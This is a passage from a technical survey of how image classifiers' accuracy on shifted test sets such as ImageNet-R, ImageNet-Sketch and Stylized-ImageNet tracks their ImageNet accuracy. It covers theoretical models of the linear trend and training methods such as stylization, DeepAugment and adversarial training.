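The ImageNet-R accuracies are nearly the same in both studies. Using 1,000 classes for the photographs instead of 200 more than halves the slope in points, raises the slope in logits, and makes the offset look over a third smaller. The photographs become harder to classify because the network has to tell apart more classes, many of them similar, while the renditions are still classified among 200.

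The mismatch can also reverse a comparison between test sets. ResNet-50 gets 35.4 percent of ImageNet-R right and 23.0 percent of ImageNet-Sketch, but its accuracy drops more on renditions (3.0 logits) than on sketches (2.4) when each is compared with photographs of the same classes. The two test sets cover different classes, so this doesn't prove that renditions are the harder medium.

Taori and colleagues repeated their main plots with all 1,000 classes on the horizontal axis to check that restricting the classes had not skewed their results. The repeated plots did not include ImageNet-R. The paper's conclusions are also about which models lie above a line, which depends less on the choice of classes than the line's slope does.

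### Narrow ranges and mixed groups of models

When two models have similar ImageNet accuracies, the slope between them is sensitive to small differences. In the results of Liu and colleagues, the logit slope for ImageNet-R is 0.85 from VGG13 to VGG19, 1.67 from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, and 1.93 from the smallest to the largest ConvNeXt. The two models in each pair differ by less than 3 points of ImageNet accuracy, so these values are not evidence that sketches and renditions suit one design better than another.

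Even when the line is fitted across the full range, a few models at one end can change its slope, so the second decimal place of any of these slopes means very little. Leaving out the three VGG networks lowers the logit slope from 1.26 to 1.15 for ImageNet-R and from 1.34 to 1.18 for ImageNet-Sketch. Drawing the line through only the weakest and strongest models instead gives slopes of 1.42 and 1.53.

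The slope also depends on how the strong models differ from the weak ones. Fang and colleagues trained the same image network to match photographs with their captions, using 30 to 100 percent of ImageNet-Captions. The logit slopes were 0.68 for ImageNet-R and 0.93 for ImageNet-Sketch, lower than with training on class labels. These models scored under 3 percent on sketches, but correcting for the chance floor raises the sketch slope only to 0.99, so the floor explains little of the difference.

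A common change to training can keep a classifier on one accuracy line while moving it off others. Most of the ImageNet-Captions classifiers were trained on crops that kept at least 90 percent of each photograph. When Fang and colleagues added mirrored photographs and ordinary random cropping, accuracy rose from 48.7 to 54.3 percent on ImageNet and from 40.0 to 45.0 percent on ImageNetV2, almost exactly as the line through the other classifiers predicts. But the classifier got slightly worse on both renditions and sketches, which put it about 4 points below the ImageNet-R line and 3 below the sketch line. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that random cropping encourages networks to rely on texture.

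### How closely models follow the lines

The r² of 0.94 for renditions and sketches is high, but the fit is clearly looser than for new photographs. On ImageNetV2, Miller and colleagues reported an r² of 0.996, and the 24 models here give 0.98. Even an r² close to 1 can hide differences that matter in practice, because much of it comes from the wide range of accuracies.

ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S both score 83.2 percent on ImageNet in the study by Liu and colleagues. They stay close on ImageNetV2, at 72.5 and 72.1, but differ by about five points on ImageNet-R (49.6 and 44.9) and ImageNet-Sketch (37.1 and 32.0). ImageNet accuracy gives a good estimate of how a standard model will do on renditions, but that estimate can easily be off by several points.

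Some of this scatter is related to network design. Three plain vision transformers with 74 to 76 percent accuracy on ImageNet score between 30.4 and 33.3 percent on ImageNet-R. The convolutional networks ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 have similar ImageNet accuracies but score 35.4 and 36.8 percent on ImageNet-R.

### Does Stylized-ImageNet follow a line?

Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet roughly follows a line across different designs, with an r² of 0.88 for the 24 models of Liu and colleagues. Removing the VGG networks leaves r² unchanged but lowers the logit slope from 2.6 to 2.0. The line is steep mostly because the weakest models score very low. VGG13 gets 2.8 percent right and ConvNeXt-L gets 23.9 percent, so the odds of a right answer rise elevenfold between them, compared with a little over twofold on ImageNet.

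The relation largely disappears when the design stays fixed and only the training changes. Among the 48 versions of ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, the ten with newer training recipes gained an average of 3.4 points on ImageNet but only 1.0 on Stylized-ImageNet. Versions with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can also differ widely on Stylized-ImageNet. The original and a version trained to favour shape both score 76.2 percent on ImageNet, but the original scores 37.1 percent on Stylized-ImageNet and the other scores 64.5. A version with stylized pictures in its training set reaches 91.0 percent on Stylized-ImageNet, with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy.

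Gavrikov and Keuper used a smaller version of the test with 16 broad categories, which is why the original ResNet-50 scores 37.1 percent on it but 7.4 percent in the 1,000-class results of Liu and colleagues. Their scores are all multiples of an eighth of a point, which suggests the test has about 800 pictures, so chance could explain differences of 2 or 3 points but not the gap between 37.1 and 64.5. An accuracy line for Stylized-ImageNet can summarize ordinary networks of different designs, but it is a poor baseline for judging a new way of training one of them.

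## A two-cue model of the slope

Published accuracies show that shifted accuracy follows a line, but not why or what sets the slope. Miller and colleagues work through a simplified case, with two classes and bell-shaped noise, in which a line has to appear. They offer it as a starting point for theory and don't claim that real images are like this.

### A theorem about signal and noise

In this setting an image is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and its label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Images with label 1 scatter around an average image $\mu$, and images with label −1 scatter around $-\mu$. The scatter is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights. It outputs 1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative.

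For images with label 1, the average score is $\theta\cdot\mu$, which is the classifier's margin. Noise makes the individual scores vary around the margin with a standard deviation of $\sigma\|\theta\|$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the weight vector. The classifier is right unless the noise pushes the score across zero, so its probit accuracy is

$$z = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

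Probit accuracy is therefore the score's signal-to-noise ratio. A margin 1.645 times the noise gives 95 percent accuracy.

The shifted images have a different average and a different amount of noise:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the fraction of the class signal that survives, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the noise grows. $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\beta$ is the distance that the average moves in that direction. (This $\beta$ is a plain number, unrelated to the accuracy line $\beta(x)$.) Putting the new values into the formula for $z$ gives

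$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,z + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction, and could move each classifier off the line by a different amount.

It is small when $d$ is large. A direction of length 1 has $d$ components whose squares add up to 1, so a typical component is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The weights point along some direction that has nothing to do with $\Delta$, so the overlap between the two is also about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 100,000 dimensions that is 0.003. The theorem puts a limit on the deviation: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

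$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Miller and colleagues simulated this with $d = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma \approx 0.032$. With these settings, a classifier with 95 percent accuracy should score about 87.5 percent after the shift, with a typical deviation from the line of 0.05 probits. If $d$ were 100 instead, the typical deviation would be 1.6 probits, enough to hide the line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

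The theorem also requires the noise to grow by the same factor in every direction. Miller and colleagues tested a version of this condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. A line fit the accuracies poorly, with an R² of 0.44, when the noise was equally strong in all directions, unlike the variation among real pictures. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the pictures.

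### Splitting the signal into shape and texture

The theorem shrinks the whole class signal by a single factor, but a pencil drawing removes some cues and leaves others. The extension that follows is this text's own illustration and not a result from Miller and colleagues. It divides the numbers in an image into a shape part and a texture part, so that the average image is $\mu = (\mu_{\text{shape}}, \mu_{\text{tex}})$ and the weights are $\theta = (\theta_{\text{shape}}, \theta_{\text{tex}})$. The share of the margin that comes from shape is

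$$s = \frac{\theta_{\text{shape}}\cdot\mu_{\text{shape}}}{\theta\cdot\mu}.$$

If the shifted images keep the shape part unchanged, the new probit accuracy depends on what happens to the texture.

- If texture becomes uninformative, as in Stylized-ImageNet, it no longer contributes to the margin but still adds noise. The margin falls to $s$ times its old value and the noise stays the same, so the probit accuracy is $sz$.
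- If texture is absent, the texture numbers are all zero and their noise disappears too. The noise in the score shrinks from $\sigma\|\theta\|$ to $\sigma\|\theta_{\text{shape}}\|$, so the probit accuracy is $sz\,\|\theta\|/\|\theta_{\text{shape}}\|$.
- If texture is reversed, each class has the other class's texture. Shape contributes $s$ to the margin and texture contributes $-(1-s)$, so the probit accuracy is $(2s-1)z$.

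The best linear classifier for the original images has weights proportional to $\mu$, so $s = \|\mu_{\text{shape}}\|^2/\|\mu\|^2$. The factor $\|\theta\|/\|\theta_{\text{shape}}\|$ then equals $1/\sqrt{s}$, and the slope for absent texture is $\sqrt{s}$. Suppose that shape supplies 40 percent of the margin and the classifier is 95 percent accurate on photographs, so $z = 1.645$.

| Texture in the shifted images | Slope in probits | Slope for $s = 0.4$ | Shifted accuracy (%) |
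|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | $s\|\theta\|/\|\theta_{\text{shape}}\|$ | 0.63 | 85.1 |
| Uninformative | $s$ | 0.40 | 74.5 |
| Reversed | $2s-1$ | −0.20 | 37.1 |

The 85.1 percent is also the most that any linear classifier could achieve from shape alone in this example. The fall from 95 to 85.1 percent therefore comes from lost information, and no change to the weights can reverse it. The further fall to 74.5 percent is avoidable, because it comes from texture weights that now pick up only noise. A classifier with those weights set to zero would score 85.1 percent on images with uninformative texture, but also only 85.1 percent on photographs.

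Texture contributes 60 percent of the margin here, but removing it lowers accuracy by less than 10 points, so cue reliance again understates how much the classifier uses texture.

The reversed case corresponds to the cue conflict experiment. With two classes, every answer matches either the shape or the texture, so the 37.1 percent is the classifier's shape bias. This bias depends on $z$ as well as $s$. A classifier with the same $s$ but only 80 percent accuracy on photographs would have a shape bias of 43.3 percent. Two models could therefore divide their evidence between shape and texture in the same way and still have different shape biases.

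### When models differ in their use of shape

The derivation assumes two equally common classes, Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions, and a linear classifier. For many models to fall on one line, they must also share the same $s$. That could happen if models differ mainly in how much weight they put on features unrelated to the label. A model trained on less data would put more weight on such features, which lowers $z$ but need not change the shares of the useful margin that come from shape and texture. When texture is absent, $\|\theta\|/\|\theta_{\text{shape}}\|$ must also be the same across models, because this shift removes noise in some directions but not others.

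If $s$ varies randomly between models, the models scatter around the line. At 95 percent accuracy on photographs, a model with $s = 0.4$ scores 74.5 percent on images with uninformative texture, and one with $s = 0.6$ scores 83.8 percent. The scatter in probits is proportional to $z$, so the points should spread farther from the line as accuracy rises above 50 percent.

The slope changes if $s$ rises or falls steadily with accuracy. Suppose a model with 80 percent accuracy has $s = 0.3$ and one with 95 percent has $s = 0.5$. Their shifted accuracies are 60.0 and 79.5 percent, which gives a slope of 0.71 probits per probit, steeper than either value of $s$. If $s$ instead fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the shifted accuracies would be 69.3 and 62.9 percent, and the more accurate model would do worse under the shift. We therefore can't treat a measured slope as an estimate of $s$ without independent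 reason to believe that $s$ is constant.

### The missing offset

The two-cue model does not fit the real data. Its lines all pass through the point where both accuracies are 50 percent, so it has no offset. The line fitted earlier to the models of Liu and colleagues predicts 29.5 percent accuracy on sketches at 80 percent on ImageNet. With two classes, sketch accuracy can fall below 50 percent only if texture is reversed, which would make the line slope downwards. But sketches mostly lack texture, and the measured line slopes upwards.

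The predicted slope is wrong too. As long as texture counts in a classifier's favour on photographs, $s$ is at most 1, so uninformative texture can't give a slope above 1 when all models share the same $s$. Absent texture can't either if the classifier is optimal. The measured probit slopes for sketches are about 1 in one comparison and 1.6 in another.

Part of the trouble seems to come from assuming only two classes. In a second illustration, each of 1,000 classes has its own score, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The right class has an average score of $m$, and the wrong classes have an average of zero. The right class must outscore all 999 wrong ones, and the highest wrong score is about 3.24 on average. An accuracy of 80 percent requires $m$ to be about 4.1. If the shift leaves 65 percent of that signal relative to the noise, $m$ falls to 2.7, below the average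 highest wrong score, and accuracy falls to about 30 percent.

If $k$ is the share of the signal-to-noise ratio that survives, the line in this version is approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = k\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) - 3.06\,(1-k).$$

In the model, removing cues produces a large offset without reversing any of them. The slope is still below 1 if $k$ is constant, so $k$ would have to rise with accuracy to match the data. The fitted sketch line, which is straight in logits, predicts about 17 percent accuracy on sketches at 70 percent on ImageNet and about 38 percent at 84. To reproduce those figures, $k$ would only have to rise from just under 0.6 to just under 0.7, which would mean that stronger networks depend slightly less on the cues that sketches remove. That is plausible, but the agreement is weak evidence because a model with a different $k$ at each accuracy can fit almost any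 curve.

A shift in a non-random direction could also produce an offset. Networks trained on the same photographs probably have similar weights, so a change such as pencil shading could shift all their scores in the wrong direction by a similar amount. The $\Delta$ term in the theorem would then lower every model's probit accuracy by about the same constant.

The images may simply be harder as well. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, describe a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. The probability of a right answer is $\Phi(\text{skill}-\text{difficulty})$. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $d_1$ and variance $v_1$ in the original test set, and $d_2$ and $v_2$ in the new one, the line is

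$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \sqrt{\frac{1+v_1}{1+v_2}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{d_1-d_2}{\sqrt{1+v_2}}.$$

Harder images give a negative offset, and images that vary less in difficulty give a slope above 1. This account can fit the sketch line, but it doesn't explain what makes a sketch difficult, and Recht and colleagues say it should not be taken as the true explanation. It also gives each classifier a single skill level, which determines both accuracies, so no classifier could be above the line.

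Recht and colleagues have evidence that the choice of images can shift the whole line. They built three versions of their new ImageNet test set from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all with checked labels. In the version that best matched how often Mechanical Turk workers had selected the original images, accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original set. In the version with the images workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. The line fitted well in both cases. Some of the offset on sketches could therefore come from which drawings a search engine returned and which ones survived checking, rather than from missing texture.

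### Models that make similar mistakes

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives a linear trend from the similarity of models' answers, without assuming bell curves or cues. The derivation starts with the images that a less accurate model gets right and a more accurate model gets wrong. If there are none, the more accurate model gets right every image that the less accurate one does, plus some more. Across 66 ImageNet models, such images were rare but not absent. They made up less than 9 percent of the test set for every pair, and less than 5 percent for 76 percent of pairs.

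Their other condition limits the size of the shift. For any three models there are eight patterns of right and wrong answers, such as "the first wrong, the other two right". Leaving out the patterns where all three are right or all three are wrong, the remaining six must have similar probabilities in the two test sets. If $P$ is a pattern's probability in the original set and $Q$ its probability in the new one, they require

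$$(1-\delta_1)P - \nu_1 \le Q \le (1+\delta_2)P + \nu_2.$$

After fixed allowances of 0.5 percentage points for $\nu_1$ and 0.8 for $\nu_2$, every pattern was at most 31 percent rarer or 38 percent more common on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

Neither condition alone is enough to keep models near a line. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, three models make mistakes independently and have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent. A shift within the measured limits can change these to 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6 percent, which leaves the middle model 16.3 points from the line through the other two. If the models were perfectly ordered, with no image that a weaker one gets right and a stronger one gets wrong, the middle model could be at most 5.5 points from the line. But a large enough shift can also move ordered models off the line, as in Mania and Sra's example where accuracies change from 60, 70 and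 80 percent to 50, 90 and 90 percent.

This account allows for an offset. If every model misclassifies a set of drawings, all the accuracies fall by the same number of points and the models stay on a line. The two unanimous patterns can therefore change freely.

But sketches may violate the limit on the other six patterns. For ordered models, the values measured on ImageNetV2 would keep the slope between roughly 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points per point, with a little extra room for $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, but the classifiers trained on parts of ImageNet-Captions had a slope of only 0.27 on sketches. Photographs and sketches evidently differ more than the two sets of photographs do, and a wider limit gives a weaker guarantee. Mania and Sra didn't measure the patterns on sketches or renditions, so their argument helps explain a line there but doesn't show that one had to appear.

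Mania and Sra also leave open why models are so similar. Under the two-cue model, one possible reason is that networks trained on the same photographs learn to divide their evidence among cues in much the same way, and then fail on the same pictures. If so, the two accounts are compatible, since a common $s$ would be one source of the similarity they start from.

### Label noise and reversed trends

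Better accuracy on photographs can also make a model worse elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show how this can happen when a model memorizes wrong labels. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the features that identify cats can't help a network fit the label, so it uses details that are irrelevant to the class, which they call nuisance features. The weights it puts on these features may do little harm on similar photographs, but they do more when the shift moves the features in a direction that lowers the score of the right class.

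Their theorem, for linear classifiers, puts a lower limit on that harm. Let $n$ be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Let $g$ measure how directly the average shift opposes those weights, $C$ be the largest score on the original images, and $r$ be the scale of random variation in the shift. For an image that the classifier assigns to the positive class, the probability that the shift reverses the answer is at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

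$$\Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau g - C/n)^2}{2r^2M^2}.$$

The result holds only when $C$ is at most $n\tau g$, that is, when the scores are small enough for the shift to overturn. The limit rises with the number of nuisance features and with the smallest weight on them. In simulations with label noise, more training data raised both, and accuracy improved on familiar data but fell on shifted data.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal in trained networks. In one experiment, they used satellite images in which the geographic region was correlated with the label, and made half of the labels noisy. Among more than 400 fine-tuned networks, those that fitted all the noisy labels had lower shifted accuracy when their ordinary accuracy was higher. Networks trained without label noise showed the usual upward trend, and networks whose training was stopped before they memorized the noise showed a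 weaker upward trend. On coloured handwritten digits, the trend was upward with little label noise and downward with more.

The upward lines on renditions and sketches show that any such effect in ImageNet classifiers is too weak to reverse the overall trend. The satellite experiment had far more label noise than the roughly 6 percent error rate estimated for ImageNet's validation labels, and its shift disrupted a correlation that the researchers had built in. Its result is still a reason not to treat the lines as a law, particularly for web data, where labels may be much noisier.

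An upward line is also poor evidence that models don't depend on misleading cues. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shift suited to testing that dependence should not produce a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies, and that most popular benchmarks produce one. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen and colleagues) says suitable shifts reverse the unreliable cues or weaken their signal enough relative to noise. The two-cue model is consistent with this for reversal only when $s$ is below 0.5, because a classifier that gets most of its margin from shape keeps an upward line even when texture is reversed. When texture is uninformative, the line rises for any positive $s$, even for a classifier that gets 90 percent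 of its margin from texture.

Averaging over a test set can hide groups of images on which the trend reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set, even though accuracy on the whole set followed an upward line.

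The two-cue model reproduces this. In a test set where half the images have uninformative texture and half have reversed texture, consider classifiers with $s = 0.4$. As their accuracy on photographs rises from 80 to 95 percent, their accuracy on the first half rises from 63.2 to 74.5 percent, while their accuracy on the second half falls from 43.3 to 37.1 percent. Their average accuracy on the test set still rises, from 53.3 to 55.8 percent. ImageNet-R mixes pictures with imitated, missing and misleading texture, so its overall line might also hide opposite trends.

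### Two ways above the line

Pretraining on other data can lift a model above the line by giving it information about the shift. The theorem assumes that the weights are independent of $\Delta$, which is true of a classifier trained only on the original images. Training data that resemble the shifted images can make the weights point partly along $\Delta$, and in high dimensions even a slight alignment can lift the model above the line. In the simulation settings used by Miller and colleagues, an overlap of 0.02 between the weights and $\Delta$ would add about 0.32 probits. For a classifier with 95 percent accuracy on the original images, this would raise accuracy after the shift from 87.5 percent, the value on the line, to 92.9 percent.

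Miller and colleagues simulated such training by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. This improved accuracy on the shifted distribution but reduced ordinary accuracy. For each amount of extra data, the classifiers fell roughly on a separate line, even though the theorem no longer guarantees one.

Pretraining could also raise $s$, even if the pretraining data contains nothing like the shifted images. The table shows the effective robustness of three classifiers from the two-cue example on images with uninformative texture. All three receive the same features, but the second and third give less weight to texture than the optimal classifier does.

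| Weight on texture, relative to the optimum | $s$ | Accuracy on photographs | Shifted accuracy | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 95.0 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 0 |
| 44% | 0.6 | 93.6 | 82.0 | 72.9 | 9.1 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 66.1 | 19.0 |

With fixed features, raising $s$ lowers accuracy on photographs, although the first 7.5 points gained on shifted images lower it by only 1.4 points. A pretrained network can avoid this loss if it has learned better shape features. It could then reach 95 percent on photographs with $s = 0.6$ and 83.8 percent on the shifted images, 9.3 points above the line.

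The two routes should lead to different results. A network that has learned what pencil strokes look like should improve on pencil drawings but perhaps not on mosaics, while one that gets more of its margin from shape should improve on both if both keep the outline. In Mania and Sra's terms, either network would recognize pictures that more accurate networks get wrong. They guessed that CLIP rises above the line because its answers differ from those of earlier models, but they didn't test this.

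Training on more data doesn't always move a model above the line. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images. Both accuracies improved, but the networks stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Classifiers built on CLIP also didn't depart significantly from the line for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest this may be because CLIP's web data contained relatively few pictures relevant to that task.

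## Retraining on ImageNet with altered images

Researchers have tried to raise classifiers above the accuracy line without collecting new labelled pictures. They keep ImageNet's photographs and labels but alter the pixels or the loss, so that textures such as fur or brick become less useful for predicting the label. Under the two-cue model, a classifier that gives less weight to texture should rise above the line but lose some accuracy on photographs.

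### Stylized training

Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the stylized copies they had made of ImageNet's training photographs. The brushwork in these copies is unrelated to the label, so weights that respond to texture no longer lower the loss. They trained another network on both the copies and the original photographs, then fine-tuned it on the originals alone.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested these networks alongside others of the same design. The table compares their results with the lines fitted earlier to Liu and colleagues' 24 standard models. It rounds effective robustness to whole points.

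| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Effective robustness | ImageNet-Sketch | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 36.2 | 1 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Stylized copies only | 60.2 | 40.2 | about 23 | 30.1 | about 20 |
| Copies and originals | 74.6 | 41.6 | 9 | 29.7 | 8 |
| Copies and originals, then originals only | 76.7 | 38.9 | 3 | 26.9 | 3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 41.0 | 4 | 28.5 | 3 |
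| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 42.3 | 6 | 29.5 | 5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 46.8 | 12 | 32.6 | 9 |

The ordinary network is within about a point of both lines, so they are a reasonable baseline for this design. The values for the network trained only on stylized copies are probably too high. Its ImageNet accuracy is well below the 69.6 percent where the lines begin, and the ImageNet-R line seems to predict too little when extended to weaker classifiers. For a classifier with 48.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the extended line predicts about 10 percent on renditions, but the one Fang and colleagues trained to that accuracy scored 21.6 percent.

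Training on both kinds of picture raised accuracy by more than 5 points on renditions and on sketches but lowered it by 1.6 points on ImageNet. The extra training on photographs restored the ImageNet accuracy but removed about two thirds of the effective robustness. The network presumably started relying on texture again as soon as doing so lowered the loss.

Most of what a model learns from stylized training seems specific to the stylization. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose from 37 to 91 percent after training on stylized copies and originals, about ten times the gain on renditions or sketches. It fell to 45 percent after the extra training on photographs. The method also takes its brushwork from outside pictures, which are paintings without subject labels. ImageNet-R includes paintings too, so some of the gain there may come from familiarity with brushwork.

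### DeepAugment and AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which alters photographs without using any art. It starts with a network that takes in an image and outputs another, such as one built for image compression. It randomly damages this network, for example by setting weights to zero or reversing their signs, and distorts the signals passing between its layers. Photographs passed through the damaged network remain recognizable but have odd colours and textures. The researchers made one altered copy of ImageNet with a compression network and another with a network that sharpens small images, then trained a ResNet-50 on both copies and the originals.

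It hardly matters whether the networks that distort the photographs are trained. A variant that passes photographs through small networks with random, untrained weights scored 42.4 percent on ImageNet-R, compared with 42.2 for the standard version. The benefit apparently comes from the variety of the distortions.

AugMix, an earlier method, applies random sequences of simple edits, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of tones, and blends the results with the original photograph. Training a ResNet-50 with both methods raised its ImageNet-R accuracy from 36.1 to 46.8 percent, while its accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes barely changed (92.1 to 92.0). Taori and colleagues estimated this network's effective robustness at 10.2 points, and that of another network trained with both methods at 11.2. Based on the lines used in the table, an ordinary network would need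 about 82 percent ImageNet accuracy to match the ResNet-50 on either renditions or sketches.

The results for AugMix alone show why comparing a retrained network only with the untreated one isn't enough. AugMix raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 5 points, to 41.1 percent, but it also raised accuracy on the matching photographs to 92.9 percent. An ordinary ResNet-101 has the same accuracy on those photographs and scores 39.3 percent on ImageNet-R. So less than 2 of the 5 points exceed the gain we would expect from a better classifier of photographs.

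Hendrycks and colleagues mainly report the gap between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renditions, which can also be misleading. An adversarially trained network has the smallest gap among their ResNet-50s, at 43.5 points, but it is the least accurate of them on both kinds of image.

### Random convolutions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced a simpler way to scramble texture in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*. For each photograph, the program picks a filter size of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels and fills the filter with random weights. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the colours in a square of that size around the old pixel. A filter of size 1 changes only the colours, while one of size 7 also scrambles details smaller than about 7 pixels. Larger outlines survive because patches that looked alike before filtering usually still look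 alike afterwards.

One version of the method uses the filtered image half the time and the original photograph otherwise. Another always blends the two in random proportions. In both versions, the program makes three variants of each photograph and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for them differ:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(\hat y^{\,j}\,\|\,\bar y).$$

Here $\hat y^{\,j}$ is the list of predicted probabilities for variant $j$, $\bar y$ is the average of the three lists, and KL measures how far one list is from another. The weight $\lambda$ was 10 in the ImageNet experiments.

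| Training of AlexNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| Random convolutions, half the time | 18.1 | 48.2 |
| Random convolutions, blended | 16.9 | 54.9 |
| Stylized | 17.6 | not given |

Xu and colleagues compared these networks with a baseline, not with the accuracy line, and did not report their ImageNet accuracy. Still, higher ImageNet accuracy is unlikely to account for a gain of nearly 8 points. At the sketch slope of 1.34 logits per logit, AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy would have to rise from about 56.5 to 68 percent to produce that gain. Random convolutions probably lowered it, as they did for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

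On the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, the half-the-time version reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on photographs from 88.2 to 83.7 percent and raised its accuracy on renditions from 33.1 to 37.4 percent. Blending reduced accuracy on photographs much further, to 72.7 percent, and raised accuracy on renditions less, to 35.8 percent. But blending did better on ImageNet-Sketch, with 30.7 percent compared with 28.8 for the half-the-time version and 20.2 for ordinary training.

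### Penalizing local prediction

Wang and colleagues left the photographs alone and changed the loss. They attached a small side classifier to an early layer of AlexNet, where each position holds information about only a small patch of the picture. The side classifier learns to guess the label from one position at a time. Meanwhile, training adjusts the early layer to make those guesses worse, while the whole network still has to give the right answer. If there are $n$ positions, the main network minimizes

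$$L_{\text{main}} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{side},i}.$$

If a patch of fur is enough to identify a dog, the side classifier's loss is small and this total is larger. The network can lower the total by using evidence that is informative only when combined across patches.

After five further passes through ImageNet with this penalty, AlexNet's accuracy on sketches rose from 12.0 to 13.1 percent. (This copy of AlexNet started out a little better than the one Xu and colleagues used.) The new network got 1,617 sketches right that the old one had missed, but missed 1,098 that the old one had got right. The new mistakes included keyboards labelled as crossword puzzles, two of them drawn with missing keys.

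Wang and colleagues compared the penalty with a baseline and rival methods, but not with the accuracy line. A rise of less than 2 points in ImageNet accuracy would explain the gain, so the gain is poor evidence that the network departed from the line. Additional image alterations raised the score to 14.9 percent, a larger gain than the penalty had produced. The penalty may be weak because later layers can still detect texture by combining patches that are uninformative on their own.

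### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes. For each batch, the program calculates which change to each pixel would raise the loss, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats this several times without exceeding a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. The network then trains on the altered photographs with their correct labels. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

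$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is its label and $\delta$ is the change to its pixels. The table shows Gavrikov and Keuper's results for different limits on the change to any one pixel, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Limit per pixel | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
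|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 35.8 | 23.5 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 73.7 | 39.4 | 24.7 | 37 |
| 1 | 72.0 | 41.0 | 24.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 69.1 | 39.3 | 23.1 | 54 |
| 4 | 63.9 | 38.9 | 21.9 | 62 |
| 8 | 54.5 | 34.8 | 18.6 | 72 |

With a limit of 1, the network gains 5 points on renditions and loses nearly 4 on ImageNet. This puts it about 12 points above the ImageNet-R line, level with DeepAugment and AugMix, although its accuracy on renditions is 6 points lower than theirs. With a limit of 8, the network is still far above the extended line but worse than the ordinary network on all three test sets.

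The limit alone doesn't determine accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had a limit of 4, but it scored only 53.8 percent on ImageNet and 31.4 percent on ImageNet-R, below the ordinary network. This may be because it was trained with a faster version of the procedure.

Accuracy on sketches rises by barely a point at best. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine patterns, such as thin pencil lines. It may also make networks depend more on colour, which the sketches lack. Kihara and colleagues' results with an adversarially trained ResNet-34 fit both ideas. The network did worse than the ordinary version on edge drawings and lost more accuracy on greyscale photographs.

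### Does more shape bias cause more robustness?

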